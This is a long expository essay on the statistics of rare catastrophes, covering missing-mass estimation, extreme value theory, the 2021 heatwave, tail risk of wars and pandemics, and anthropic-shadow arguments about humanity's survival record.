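The proof starts from a distribution in which the kinds of event have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Mossel and Ohannessian split every kind after the first into a pair, giving one member a quarter of that kind's probability and the other three quarters. The observer does not know which is which.

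Suppose a sample contains every kind more common than a certain pair, one member of that pair, and nothing else. If the pair has a total probability of T, all the rarer pairs together also have a total of T. The missing mass is 1.75T if the unseen member has the larger share of the pair's probability, and 1.25T if it has the smaller share. The first value is 40% larger than the second, but the sample is identical in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong by at least a sixth of the true value in one of them.

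Mossel and Ohannessian show that if the sample size doubles with each successive pair, the confusing kind of sample always has at least a small fixed probability. They then give each pair, in order, the arrangement that the estimator handles badly, so the estimator fails on the finished distribution at every sample size in the series. Knowing how they built the family of distributions would not help the estimator's designer, who would still not know which arrangement they had chosen for the next pair.

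The proof guarantees an error of only one part in 10,000, with a probability of only one in 10,000, although Mossel and Ohannessian say they made no real effort to improve these numbers.

Ayed and colleagues found a simpler proof that gives a better idea of the size of the problem. They treat the unknown distribution as random, with a standard Bayesian prior called a Dirichlet process. Under the version they use, the chance that the missing mass exceeds x after n observations is (1 − x)ⁿ for any sample, regardless of how many kinds it contains or how many of them appear only once.

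Under the prior, the missing mass after 1,000 observations has a 90% chance of being between about 0.005% and 0.3%, a range whose top is nearly 60 times its bottom. A million observations would lower both ends a thousandfold but leave the ratio unchanged. Any estimate has at most about a 7% chance of being within 10% of the true value, and at most about a 47% chance of being within a factor of two. Since every estimator is this inaccurate on average over the prior, each must be at least as inaccurate on some particular distribution.

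Under the same Dirichlet prior, a well-chosen estimate has about a 94% chance of being within a factor of ten, which might encourage a protector who needs only the right order of magnitude. But this accuracy depends on the prior. If probabilities can decrease faster than the prior typically allows, the two-world argument applies again and the error can be arbitrarily large.

The same limit applies to continuous quantities, such as flood height. Mossel and Ohannessian sketch a parallel proof for the chance that the next observation will exceed the largest so far. They move probability between neighbouring stretches of a smooth, exponentially falling curve instead of splitting kinds into pairs.

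If a river's yearly peaks are independent and all follow one continuous distribution, the chance that next year's peak sets a new record lies between about 0.05% and 3% for nine out of ten 100-year data series, whatever the distribution is. To narrow that range for a particular river, hydrologists have to use the heights of past floods and assume that the distribution's tail keeps a regular shape above the highest flood measured, as they do when they fit a curve to it.

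### Assumptions that make learning possible

Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014) showed that Good–Turing can achieve a small relative error if the expected number of kinds seen exactly once keeps growing with the sample. When each kind is half as likely as the last, that number stays at about 1.4 however large the sample becomes, so the actual count depends mostly on chance. In ordinary language the expected number keeps rising, since even a very long text contains many words that occur only once. This is one reason the method has been so useful to linguists.

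The usual way to ensure such growth is to assume a **regularly varying tail**, meaning roughly that the probabilities of the kinds fall as a power of their rank. In one such distribution, the tenth most common kind is a hundred times rarer than the most common. Ayed and colleagues show that Good–Turing's relative error then shrinks as n^(−α/2), where α is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger for heavier tails. For exact power laws, no estimator improves on that rate. In the example above, α is 1/2, so halving the relative error takes 16 times as much data.

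*Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) concludes that estimating a fixed small probability usually takes more data when the tail is heavy than when it is light.

An analyst can instead assume a small parametric family, meaning a formula with only one or a few unknown numbers. Suppose the analyst knows that each kind of event is rarer than the one before by the same factor, but does not know the factor. The analyst can estimate the factor from the common kinds, then use the formula to estimate the probability of everything unseen. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that this works. This family has a light tail, so their remark that heavy tails are "both necessary and sufficient" for estimating rare events is too strong. But everything the analyst learns about the unseen kinds depends on the formula. If the pattern breaks just beyond the rarest kind observed, the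 analyst cannot detect this from the data.

Ayed and colleagues defend the assumption of regularly varying tails by pointing out that power laws appear in many fields. Researchers can check this assumption for words or species, because they have large samples with thousands of kinds. Catastrophes are far fewer, and it is often unclear what should count as a kind. The influenza of 1918 and the coronavirus of 2020 could be two examples of one kind of disaster or one example each of two kinds. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next disaster will be of a new kind is 100% if we count each of ten past disasters as its own kind, but 0% if we sort the same ten into two groups of five.

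Even a well-established pattern among survivable disasters would not automatically extend to disasters that kill everyone. Extending it would require an explanation of why the same process produces both kinds, and that explanation would have to come from knowledge of causes, because the counts include only disasters that had survivors.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A **black ball** is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has never drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Once a ball is drawn, humanity cannot put it back.

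Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world greatly strengthens preventive policing and global governance. He counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, so people would survive some black balls and could learn from them. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

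*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (Tabarrok, 2022) claims that statistics cannot settle the question until somebody draws a black ball or the urn is empty. This is right if the question is whether the urn contains any black balls, because an urn with one black ball among a billion would almost certainly have produced the same history as an urn with none. But a protector mainly wants to know the chance of drawing one soon. If every draw had the same independent chance of being black, 1,000 draws without a black ball would put the chance per draw below about 0.3%.

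It is much harder to say how many draws there have been. Robert Harling (2020), in *A toy model for technological existential risk*, applied Laplace's rule of succession to the urn. After n clean draws, the rule gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) that at least one of the next m will be black. He tried several ways of counting a draw:

| What counts as one draw | Clean draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of a black ball in the next century |
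|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year since about 1750 | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
| $1 billion of world output since 1750 | 3.9 million | 38 million | 90% |

Harling warns against taking the model too literally. The size of the unit hardly matters, and counting every $2 billion of output as a draw would still give 90%. The answer depends on how much invention the next century will bring compared with the past, which nobody can determine from a list of past inventions.

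In a comment on the post, Nuño Sempere objected that Laplace's rule gives zero probability to an urn without black balls. If someone starts with even odds that the urn has none, the 28% in the table falls to about 0.1%. The drop is so large partly because Laplace's uniform prior puts most of its weight on high rates, which 250 draws without a black ball make very unlikely.

The chance of drawing a black ball is also unlikely to stay constant. Bostrom says the urn is presumably "highly tubular", because people must invent some technologies before others. Harling adds that the black balls may lie further down, in which case safe early draws are poor evidence about later ones. Tabarrok points out that one invention can neutralise another, as a cheap vaccine might neutralise an engineered virus, so whether a ball is black can depend on what people have already drawn.

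Good–Turing estimation doesn't help with inventions. People can invent something only once, so every invention is a kind seen once, and the estimated chance that the next will be new is 100%. An analyst could group inventions into classes such as explosives and vaccines, but the estimate would then depend on the grouping, as it does for disasters.

Past draws support a bound on the probability of an unseen event when the draws resemble one another. If chemists had made 30,000 compounds of one family and none had exploded, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 such compounds would explode. The bound would not apply to a different family.

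Nuclear weapons were a new kind of invention in this sense. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough. The list of inventions up to 1933 could have been the same in either case, so physicists had to study nuclear reactions, rather than count earlier inventions, to learn how hard a bomb would be to make.

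In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies and the links between them, so that researchers can find the dangerous ones before anyone builds them. He thinks this is feasible because engineers develop every technology in steps, usually from neighbouring ones. He acknowledges that a critic might object that a technology nobody has predicted is probably only weakly connected to existing knowledge. He answers that people have often wrongly declared technical tasks impossible, and that sceptics should have to prove their case. The critic's objection seems stronger for dangers nobody has imagined. A map would supply structure that counting lacks, but nobody could tell from the map how much was missing from it.

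## What smaller disasters say about larger ones

The methods described so far count events and ignore their size. With **extreme value theory**, analysts can use the sizes of common floods, heatwaves, wars and epidemics to estimate how often far larger ones will occur. Davison, Padoan and Ribatet (2012), in *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes*, give the example of the Dutch Delta Commission, which based its standard for sea flooding in North and South Holland on a level that the sea exceeds once in 10,000 years on average. Tide records are much shorter than that, so engineers have to extrapolate from them.

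### Yearly maxima

One way to begin is to keep only the highest value from each year, such as a river's yearly peak. A theorem from the first half of the twentieth century describes how such maxima behave when each is the largest of many independent readings. If their distribution settles into any stable shape as the blocks of readings get longer, the shape must belong to one family, the **generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution**. Under it, the chance that the year's highest value is no more than x is

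G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here μ sets the typical size of a yearly maximum and σ sets how much the maxima vary. The shape parameter ξ describes the tail. If ξ is negative, the values cannot exceed μ − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the chance of exceeding a high level falls exponentially as the level rises, and if ξ is positive, it falls more slowly, as a power law.

The generalized extreme value (GEV) family is the only one that can describe maxima over long periods, because it alone keeps its form when maxima are combined. The highest flood of a century, for example, is also the highest of its ten decade maxima, so a formula that describes decade maxima must also describe century maxima after a shift and a change of scale.

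Suppose a river has μ = 3 metres and σ = 0.5 metres. Its median yearly peak is about 3.2 metres whether ξ is −0.2, 0 or 0.2. The flood that comes once in ten years is also similar, at 3.9, 4.1 and 4.4 metres. But an eight-metre flood is impossible if ξ is −0.2, comes once in about 22,000 years if ξ is 0, and comes once in about 240 years if ξ is 0.2. The town behind the flood wall could observe the river for decades without learning which value of ξ is correct.

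### Values above a threshold

Yearly maxima waste data, since the second-worst flood of a bad year may be higher than the worst flood of a quiet one. Analysts can instead keep every value above a high threshold and study the excesses, meaning the amounts by which those values exceed it. For a high enough threshold, the excesses approximately follow the **generalized Pareto distribution**. The chance that a value above the threshold exceeds it by more than y is

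(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The shape parameter is the same as in the GEV, but σ is generally different. *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short* (Patel and Schneider, 2025) fitted both distributions to nearly 13,000 years of simulated rainfall and got almost identical results for events rarer than once in six years.

The formula is very sensitive to ξ. With σ = 1, the chance of exceeding the threshold by more than 20 is:

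| Shape parameter ξ | Chance that an excess is larger than 20 |
|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 in a billion |
| 0.2 | 3 in 10,000 |

With a sample of 100 excesses, the standard error of the estimate of ξ is about 0.1, so the 95% range extends about 0.2 either side of the estimate. An analyst whose best estimate is zero cannot rule out any row of the table. Collecting 10,000 excesses would narrow that analyst's 95% range to between −0.02 and 0.02, but the chance of an excess above 20 could still be anywhere from about 8 in a trillion to 5 in 100 million, a factor of some 6,000.

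Lowering the threshold adds data but also brings in ordinary values that the formula may not describe. Raising it improves the fit but leaves too few values to estimate ξ well. Analysts use graphs and statistical tests to choose a compromise.

### What justifies the extrapolation

The theory requires the domain-of-attraction condition. As the threshold rises towards the largest possible value, the distribution of the excesses, suitably rescaled, must converge to the generalized Pareto form. In their review of the field, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) note that a large majority of well-known distributions meet this condition. It is much weaker than assuming a particular distribution for all the data, which is why the method is widely used.

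But the condition describes the limit as the threshold rises, and analysts apply the formula at a threshold low enough to leave them some data. Suppose most excesses follow an exponential curve with an average of 1, but one in 10,000 comes from a rare process, also exponential, with an average of 20. The chance of an excess above 20 is then about 1 in 27,000, some 18,000 times higher than the common process alone would give. A sample of 100 excesses has a 99% chance of containing none from the rare process. The mixture meets the domain-of-attraction condition, but the rare process dominates only for excesses above about 10, and the largest of 100 excesses will usually be around 5.

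Analysts therefore have to assume that the regular behaviour of the far tail begins within the range they have observed. Davison and his co-authors call this "an act of faith". They add that uncertainty can grow sharply further into the tail, and that the resulting "alarmingly wide" confidence intervals seem intrinsic to the problem.

More recent work has not removed the assumption. Engelke and colleagues accept the same limit as the work on missing mass, but describe progress elsewhere. Researchers have combined extreme value theory with machine learning to estimate how extremes depend on many other variables, and have proved error guarantees for finite samples. However, those guarantees depend on the number of extreme observations, not the much larger total. When several quantities can be extreme together, such as rainfall in neighbouring valleys, no single formula covers every possible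 tail. Flexible learning methods used alone do worse, because they assume almost nothing and so behave arbitrarily outside their data. For example, AI weather models have predicted record-breaking events less accurately than physical models have.

### The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the north-western United States and western Canada broke temperature records by large margins and killed hundreds of people. Weather stations there had decades of reliable records, so the heatwave was a fair test of extrapolating from good data.

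Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, used summer maximum temperatures from 438 US stations for 1950 to 2020. They first applied the standard method, which fits a separate GEV distribution to each station and allows for warming caused by greenhouse gases. Where ξ is negative, the fitted distribution has a highest possible temperature. The 2021 temperature exceeded this limit at 38% of the stations, so an analyst using this method in 2020 would have given the event a probability of zero there. Wehner, Risser and colleagues (2024), in *Statistically impossible temperatures*, concluded that such models are "not fit for the purpose" of estimating how climate change affected the event's probability.

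This could have been bad luck. Zeder, Sippel and Fischer (2023) tested that possibility in *A systematic evaluation of return period estimates from short observational records*, using large collections of climate simulations. They applied the standard method to only 71 years from a single run, about as much data as a real station provides, and compared the result with the right answer, calculated from all the runs together. The method was biased towards underestimating the temperature expected once in 100 years, so it made extreme heat look rarer than it was.

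Zeder (2023), in *Are return period estimates from observational records reliable for low-likelihood heatwave events?*, traces the error in these estimates to the shape parameter, which the usual fitting method tends to underestimate when the record is short. The simulations also produced heatwaves like the one in 2021 that would have been impossible under the model fitted beforehand. Bayesian fitting reduced the bias but did not remove it, and the commonly used symmetric confidence intervals misrepresented the uncertainty. Adding the heatwave to the data afterwards did not solve the problem, because data are not a random sample when an extreme event prompted the study.

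Patel and Schneider found a similar bias in a simulated climate with no warming trend, but it mostly disappeared once records reached 30 to 50 years. The two results are compatible, because Zeder and his colleagues found that rapid warming makes the bias worse. Patel and Schneider also showed that combining estimates from many ten-year records does not help much. The estimates tend to err in the same direction, so averaging them reduces the scatter but leaves the bias.

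Analysing the stations together from the start does help. Zhang and colleagues added drought, El Niño and urban growth to the station-by-station fits, which reduced the share of "impossible" temperatures from 38% to 28%. Also assuming that neighbouring stations have similar climates reduced it to 10%, and then allowing for one heatwave striking many stations at once reduced it to 3.4%. They left the 2021 temperatures out of the fits, but they knew about the event when they built the model. Some of their choices mattered a good deal, since the share was 9.4% when they left out urban growth.

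A worldwide test is less open to this objection. Risser (2024), in *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*, set aside 1,541 exceptionally high temperatures recorded since 1901 and fitted the models to the remaining data from nearly 8,000 stations. Only 16% of the exceptional temperatures were very likely (at least 90% probability) to be below the maximum estimated by the standard method, compared with 86% for the full spatial model. The number that were impossible under the model, with or without climate change, fell from 406 to 51. But the improvement was uneven, and in Australia half of the exceptional temperatures still exceeded the best estimate of the maximum.

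Risser's comparison also shows how hard it is to choose a model for extremes using ordinary data. The simplest model scored best on a standard measure of fit that penalises complexity, calculated on the data used to fit it, but did worst on the exceptional temperatures. The full spatial model did best on those by a wide margin.

A model can also treat an event as possible but give it the wrong probability. An estimated maximum of 100°C would have been above every temperature in the test, but useless. *Comparing Local Versus Hemispheric Perspectives of Extreme Heat Events* (Van Loon, 2023) reports published estimates for the 2021 heatwave that range from once in 200 years to once in 100,000, with the longest based on climate simulations. These estimates are for one region, and such an event is much more likely to happen somewhere in a hemisphere than in any particular region.

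Spatial pooling worked because thousands of stations had measured the same kind of event under similar physical laws. Someone trying to prevent the end of civilisation has records from only one planet.

### Deaths in wars and pandemics

Temperatures usually have a negative ξ and a finite maximum, while deaths in war have a large positive ξ. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 331 that killed more than 25,000 and estimated ξ at 1.5, with a standard error of 0.12.

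With ξ at 1.5, wars that kill ten times as many people are only about five times rarer. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds about twice as much to the average death toll as the step before. The sum never converges, so the fitted distribution has an infinite average.

No war can kill more people than are alive, so the true average must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb set the limit at the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion and stretched the scale before fitting the curve. If L is the smallest death toll they include, H is the world population and Y is the number of deaths, they replace Y with

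φ(Y) = L − H log[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

This barely changes the figures for any war on record. A toll of 73 million, Cirillo and Taleb's figure for the Second World War, becomes 73.4 million. But a toll of 3.6 billion, half of humanity, becomes 5 billion, and a toll equal to the whole population becomes infinite. The stretched figures have no upper limit, so they could fit an ordinary heavy tail to them, convert the result back to deaths and calculate a finite average. They call this average the **shadow mean**, because it includes possible wars too large and too rare to appear in the data.

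The calculation scales each death toll to the 2015 population. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths on that scale, the shadow mean is 36.9 million deaths, roughly twice the simple average of 17.7 million. The simple average is too low because a typical sample from a heavy tail contains none of the very largest events, even though those events contribute much of the true average.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the same method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC. They estimated ξ at 1.62 and found a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, compared with a simple average of 13.9 million. But only about 25 epidemics were that large, so the standard error of ξ is 0.52 and its 95% range runs from about 0.6 to 2.6. They acknowledge that more data might bring ξ below 1, which would make the average finite even without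 a population limit. They would still regard the tail as very heavy, as it would be at any value in that range.

The data for both studies are poor. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million deaths. The usual figure of 13 million is based on a fall in the number of people counted for tax, which might partly reflect a shortage of tax collectors. Historians also group separate campaigns under names such as the Mongol invasions, so some very large "wars" in the data may not have been single events. The data also omit all wars in the Americas before Europeans arrived.

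Cirillo and Taleb answer that ξ hardly changes when they vary the death tolls within the historians' ranges or remove some of the conflicts at random. That is good evidence that the tail of recorded wars is heavy, since random errors in individual tolls matter less when the tolls vary by factors of thousands. It does not rule out errors that all run in the same direction, such as habitual exaggeration of the greatest massacres. Their test for pandemics was weaker because they varied each death toll by at most 20%, although their table gives a range of 17 million to 100 million for the influenza of 1918.

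Scaling past death tolls to the modern population is also questionable. The Three Kingdoms wars in third-century China killed about 38 million people, or 19% of the world's population, which is equivalent to almost 1.4 billion deaths in 2015. Scaling therefore gives some of the greatest weight in the tail to wars with some of the least reliable records.

Wars can have linked causes, as the Second World War grew partly out of the First, but Cirillo and Taleb argue that the death toll of one war need not determine that of the next. They found that large conflicts since 1500 were spread through time much as independent events would be, with no trend. They therefore reject the claim that the decades since 1945 show a decline in war. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths have come on average 93 years apart, so a gap of 60 years would occur about half the time by chance. Scaling the tolls to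 modern population shortens the average gap to 35 years and lowers the chance to 18%. Both chances are too high to establish a decline, but the risk may still have changed.

Changing conditions are a more serious problem. Cirillo and Taleb themselves point out that a Roman war could not have reached Australia, while modern weapons and connections could spread a war everywhere. This is a good reason to worry about modern wars, but it weakens the case for putting Roman and nuclear wars on one curve. If the upper part of the curve describes nuclear war, wars fought with swords are doubtful evidence about its shape.

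Well over half of the shadow mean for war comes from conflicts that would kill a larger share of humanity than any on record. The fitted curve implies that about 1 in 440 conflicts above the threshold would kill at least half of all people. At that rate, a record of 300 conflicts above the threshold would have an even chance of including none that deadly. The shadow mean is a useful warning against treating the average of past wars as the average of possible ones, but as an estimate of how bad future wars will be, it depends mostly on a part of the curve that nobody can check against data.

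### Dragon kings

Extrapolation can also fail because the largest disasters come from a different process. The physicist Didier Sornette calls events **dragon kings** when they are too large to fit the distribution of the rest. A dragon is a different kind of animal, and a king may be far richer than the distribution of his subjects' wealth would suggest. Sornette argues that such events often arise when a process starts to amplify itself, so that a disturbance that would normally die out grows.

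Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Sornette looked for dragon kings among nuclear accidents in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017). They collected the costs of 175 incidents and accidents at nuclear facilities. The two most expensive, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 combined.

They found that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the median cost of an accident fell to less than a third of its earlier level, but the tail of the cost distribution became extremely heavy, with ξ between about 1.7 and 2. Among the largest accidents, they found signs of a further "runaway disaster" regime, in both costs and radiation releases, that even this heavy tail did not explain. Such a regime is physically plausible. Operators usually regain control of a damaged reactor, but if they fail to cool it, the heat can destroy the equipment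 they need to stop the accident.

The evidence for a separate regime is limited because it rests on very few accidents. When ξ is near 2, one or two events will often outweigh all the others even without a separate regime, so the enormous cost of Chernobyl and Fukushima does not by itself prove that they were dragon kings. The change after 1979 is troubling either way, because an inspector who saw typical accidents becoming cheaper could reasonably have concluded that nuclear power was becoming safer, even though the risk of a very expensive accident remained or grew. Measures that stop small failures may do little to stop a rare failure that gets past all of them.

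The 2021 heatwave may have been a milder example of the same problem. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adding the 2021 temperatures made the GEV fit significantly worse at many stations, as if the new data came from a different distribution. Meteorologists have suggested that the temperatures were so unusual because a band of moist air over the Pacific had warmed the air several days earlier, before high pressure pushed it down and heated it further. Forecasters predicted the extreme temperatures several days ahead because their models simulated the physics of the atmosphere, whereas a curve fitted to past summers reflects only the combinations of weather that occurred in them.

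### Catastrophes with no smaller version

Asteroid impacts, the exception Bostrom noted, are well suited to extrapolation from small events to large ones because large and small asteroids obey the same laws of motion, and astronomers can count many of the large ones while they are still in space.

A war or pandemic that killed everyone might differ in kind from one that killed almost everyone. In a world of 7.2 billion people, a disaster that killed 7.1 billion would have nearly the same death toll as one that killed everyone, but it would leave 100 million survivors. To kill them too, a disease would have to reach remote islands and isolated villages and keep spreading when few people were left to carry it. Data on how past epidemics spread through crowded cities provide little information about whether a disease could do this.

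On Cirillo and Taleb's fitted curve, a war that killed at least half of humanity would have about a 15% chance of leaving fewer than 10,000 survivors and no chance of killing everyone. Both figures depend on the logarithm they use to stretch the scale near the population limit. A different formula could treat every recorded war almost the same and still give completely different figures for wars near that limit.

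Some catastrophes have no smaller version. If a particle collider could start a reaction that consumed the Earth, there would be no earlier accidents that consumed only a laboratory or a town. Each run would either start the reaction or leave the planet unharmed. Physicists would therefore have no accident sizes for fitting the tail of a distribution, and the only statistical evidence from past runs would be how many there had been.

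## What humanity's own survival shows

Humanity has survived for some 200,000 years, about 2,600 times the length of the nuclear record. No asteroid, volcano, disease or other natural hazard has wiped out the species in that time, which should put a low upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. But if humanity had died out, nobody would be here to study the record, and researchers disagree about whether this makes the record misleading.

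### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated a limit on the chance that natural causes will end the species in any given year. They based it on humanity's survival so far rather than on the summed probabilities of known hazards, which might leave something out. Humanity has survived the unknown natural hazards as well as the known ones, so the limit covers the total risk from both.

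Anatomically modern fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues round to 200,000. If the extinction rate has a constant value μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is

e^(−μt)

If the annual extinction rate p is small and constant, humanity's chance of surviving n years is almost exactly (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula for a run of years without a catastrophe. Humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years at a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, and about a 10% chance at 1 in 87,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1 in 67,000.

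The choice of prior matters less here than it did for the nuclear record. Someone would have to start out thinking a rate of 1 in 14,000 was more than a million times as likely as a very low rate to end up thinking the two were equally likely.

The bound is tighter if the record starts earlier:

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly rate that gives a 10% chance of survival | Yearly rate that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
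|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Similar but older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The two-million-year record in the last row limits only the rate of disasters that would have killed every kind of human. A single species could have faced a higher risk, because a genus can survive while species within it, such as *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, die out.

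Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their bounds on human extinction risk against other species. At the highest extinction rate they cite for mammals, a typical species has about a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out each year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the median span for humans and their closest extinct relatives is about 970,000 years after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years. All these figures are consistent with the bounds from the human record.

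By one estimate, volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, about five times as often as the 1 in 87,000 limit would allow if each one ended humanity. But such eruptions are probably much less deadly than that. People in South Africa thrived before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years, which happened at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago. Most other great apes show no collapse in numbers at that time either, which suggests that humans did not need extraordinary luck to survive.

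Humanity's survival record puts no upper bound on the risks that technology creates, because the calculation assumes that the danger today is no greater than the one early humans faced, and nuclear weapons have existed for less than 0.1% of the record. Modern conditions may also make natural hazards worse, since a disease that would once have died out in one region can now spread by air travel. The bounds on natural risk still help to test claims about such a disease. Anyone who puts its yearly chance of causing extinction at 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest bound.

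Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. They cite President Kennedy, who put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk that year would still have been more than four times their weakest bound. This comparison depends on Kennedy's guess and an assumed chance of extinction, so it is much less secure than the bound.

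### The survivor's objection

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that a long history of survival gives people a false sense of security. If some cosmic disaster sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, a few planets would still escape by luck, and anyone able to study the past would be living on one of them. This is an **observation selection effect**, a possible distortion that arises because only survivors can look at the record.

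In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), the astronomer Milan Ćirković illustrated the effect with a simple model. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 possible histories, 500 have no eruption. Humanity survives in 50 of the other 500. That leaves 550 histories with survivors, and only 50 of them, or 1 in 11, contain an eruption. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high as the frequency among survivors. If P is the chance of a catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving histories that contain a catastrophe is

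PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

As Q falls to zero, this share falls to zero too, however likely the catastrophe was.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named the effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). The **anthropic shadow** covers past catastrophes that would have prevented anyone from existing to discover them. They concluded that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that nobody could survive. They expected the shadow to affect estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and giant solar flares, to the extent that scientists base these on traces found on Earth. They expected little effect on estimates for black hole collisions, which astronomers can base on observations of the rest of the galaxy.

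Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their own bounds against this objection by asking how likely a 200,000-year record would be for a species that had already become able to study its past. If that ability arises by chance at a constant rate, however slow, the limit of 1 in 87,000 rises only to about 1 in 53,000. If the extinction rate were high, few species would survive long enough to study their past, and most of those would have developed that ability unusually early. Their histories would therefore be shorter than humanity's.

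The correction is large only if science almost never develops early. In the extreme case, if science always took exactly 200,000 years to develop, every species that studied its past would find that it had survived at least that long, whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible because human development has varied so much between places. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

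### The date of Earth's formation

Tegmark and Bostrom argued that the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, is evidence free of the selection effect. If catastrophes were frequent, they reasoned, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date and multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), where t is the time from the Big Bang to the planet's formation and τ is the average time between catastrophes. If τ were less than 1.1 billion years, an observer would have less than a 0.1% chance of living on a planet that formed as late as Earth. They concluded that such catastrophes happen less than once per billion years.

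Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, replied that under Tegmark and Bostrom's own assumptions, the formation date provides no information about the rate of catastrophes. They had assumed that catastrophes strike at a constant rate and that the chance of observers evolving does not depend on when a planet formed. Suppose one planet formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang and another after 9 billion, and both need 4.5 billion years to produce observers. If catastrophes strike each planet once per billion years on average, each has a 1.1% chance of lasting that long. Their chances would also be equal at any other rate. Tegmark and Bostrom's extra factor makes sense only if a catastrophe can ruin a planet's prospects before it forms, which an asteroid impact cannot do.

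Vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space, is an exception. It would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything in its path and preventing new planets from forming. The danger would therefore begin at the Big Bang, and the later planet in the example would be about 55 times less likely than the earlier one to produce observers.

In a revised version of their paper, which thanks Kent for spotting loopholes, Tegmark and Bostrom use the formation date only for vacuum decay. For hypothetical objects that would swallow planets, they point out that none of the Sun's other planets has turned into a black hole. In most cases, people on Earth would have survived this and could have detected it. Kent's objection therefore defeats the general argument but not the limit on vacuum decay. Tegmark and Bostrom say their limits do not cover disasters that only new technology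 makes possible, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes.

### Thomas's argument

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the shadow does not bias estimates from the historical record. He begins with an example in which Jacob flips a coin of unknown bias many times and gets heads on, say, 10% of the flips. Jacob should conclude that the chance of heads is close to 10%.

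Suppose Jacob's dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but stays quiet throughout. The dog's silence gives Jacob no reason to change his estimate of the coin's bias. Silence is more likely when there are few heads, but Jacob has already counted the heads, and for any given number of heads, the chance of silence doesn't depend on the coin's bias.

Thomas next replaces heads with volcanic eruptions on Earth, and barks with eruptions that kill everyone there. Jill, who is safe on Mars, studies Earth's history and finds eruptions in 10% of past periods, none of which killed everyone. Her evidence has the same form as Jacob's, so she should put the chance of an eruption at about 10%.

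Jack lives on Earth and would not exist if an eruption had been fatal. He and Jill can know all the same facts about Earth's history, including that they both exist. The only relevant thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack. Given the facts they share, he could only have been Jack or Jill, whatever the eruption rate. Learning which one he is therefore gives him no reason to prefer one rate to another, so he should trust the observed frequency if Jill should.

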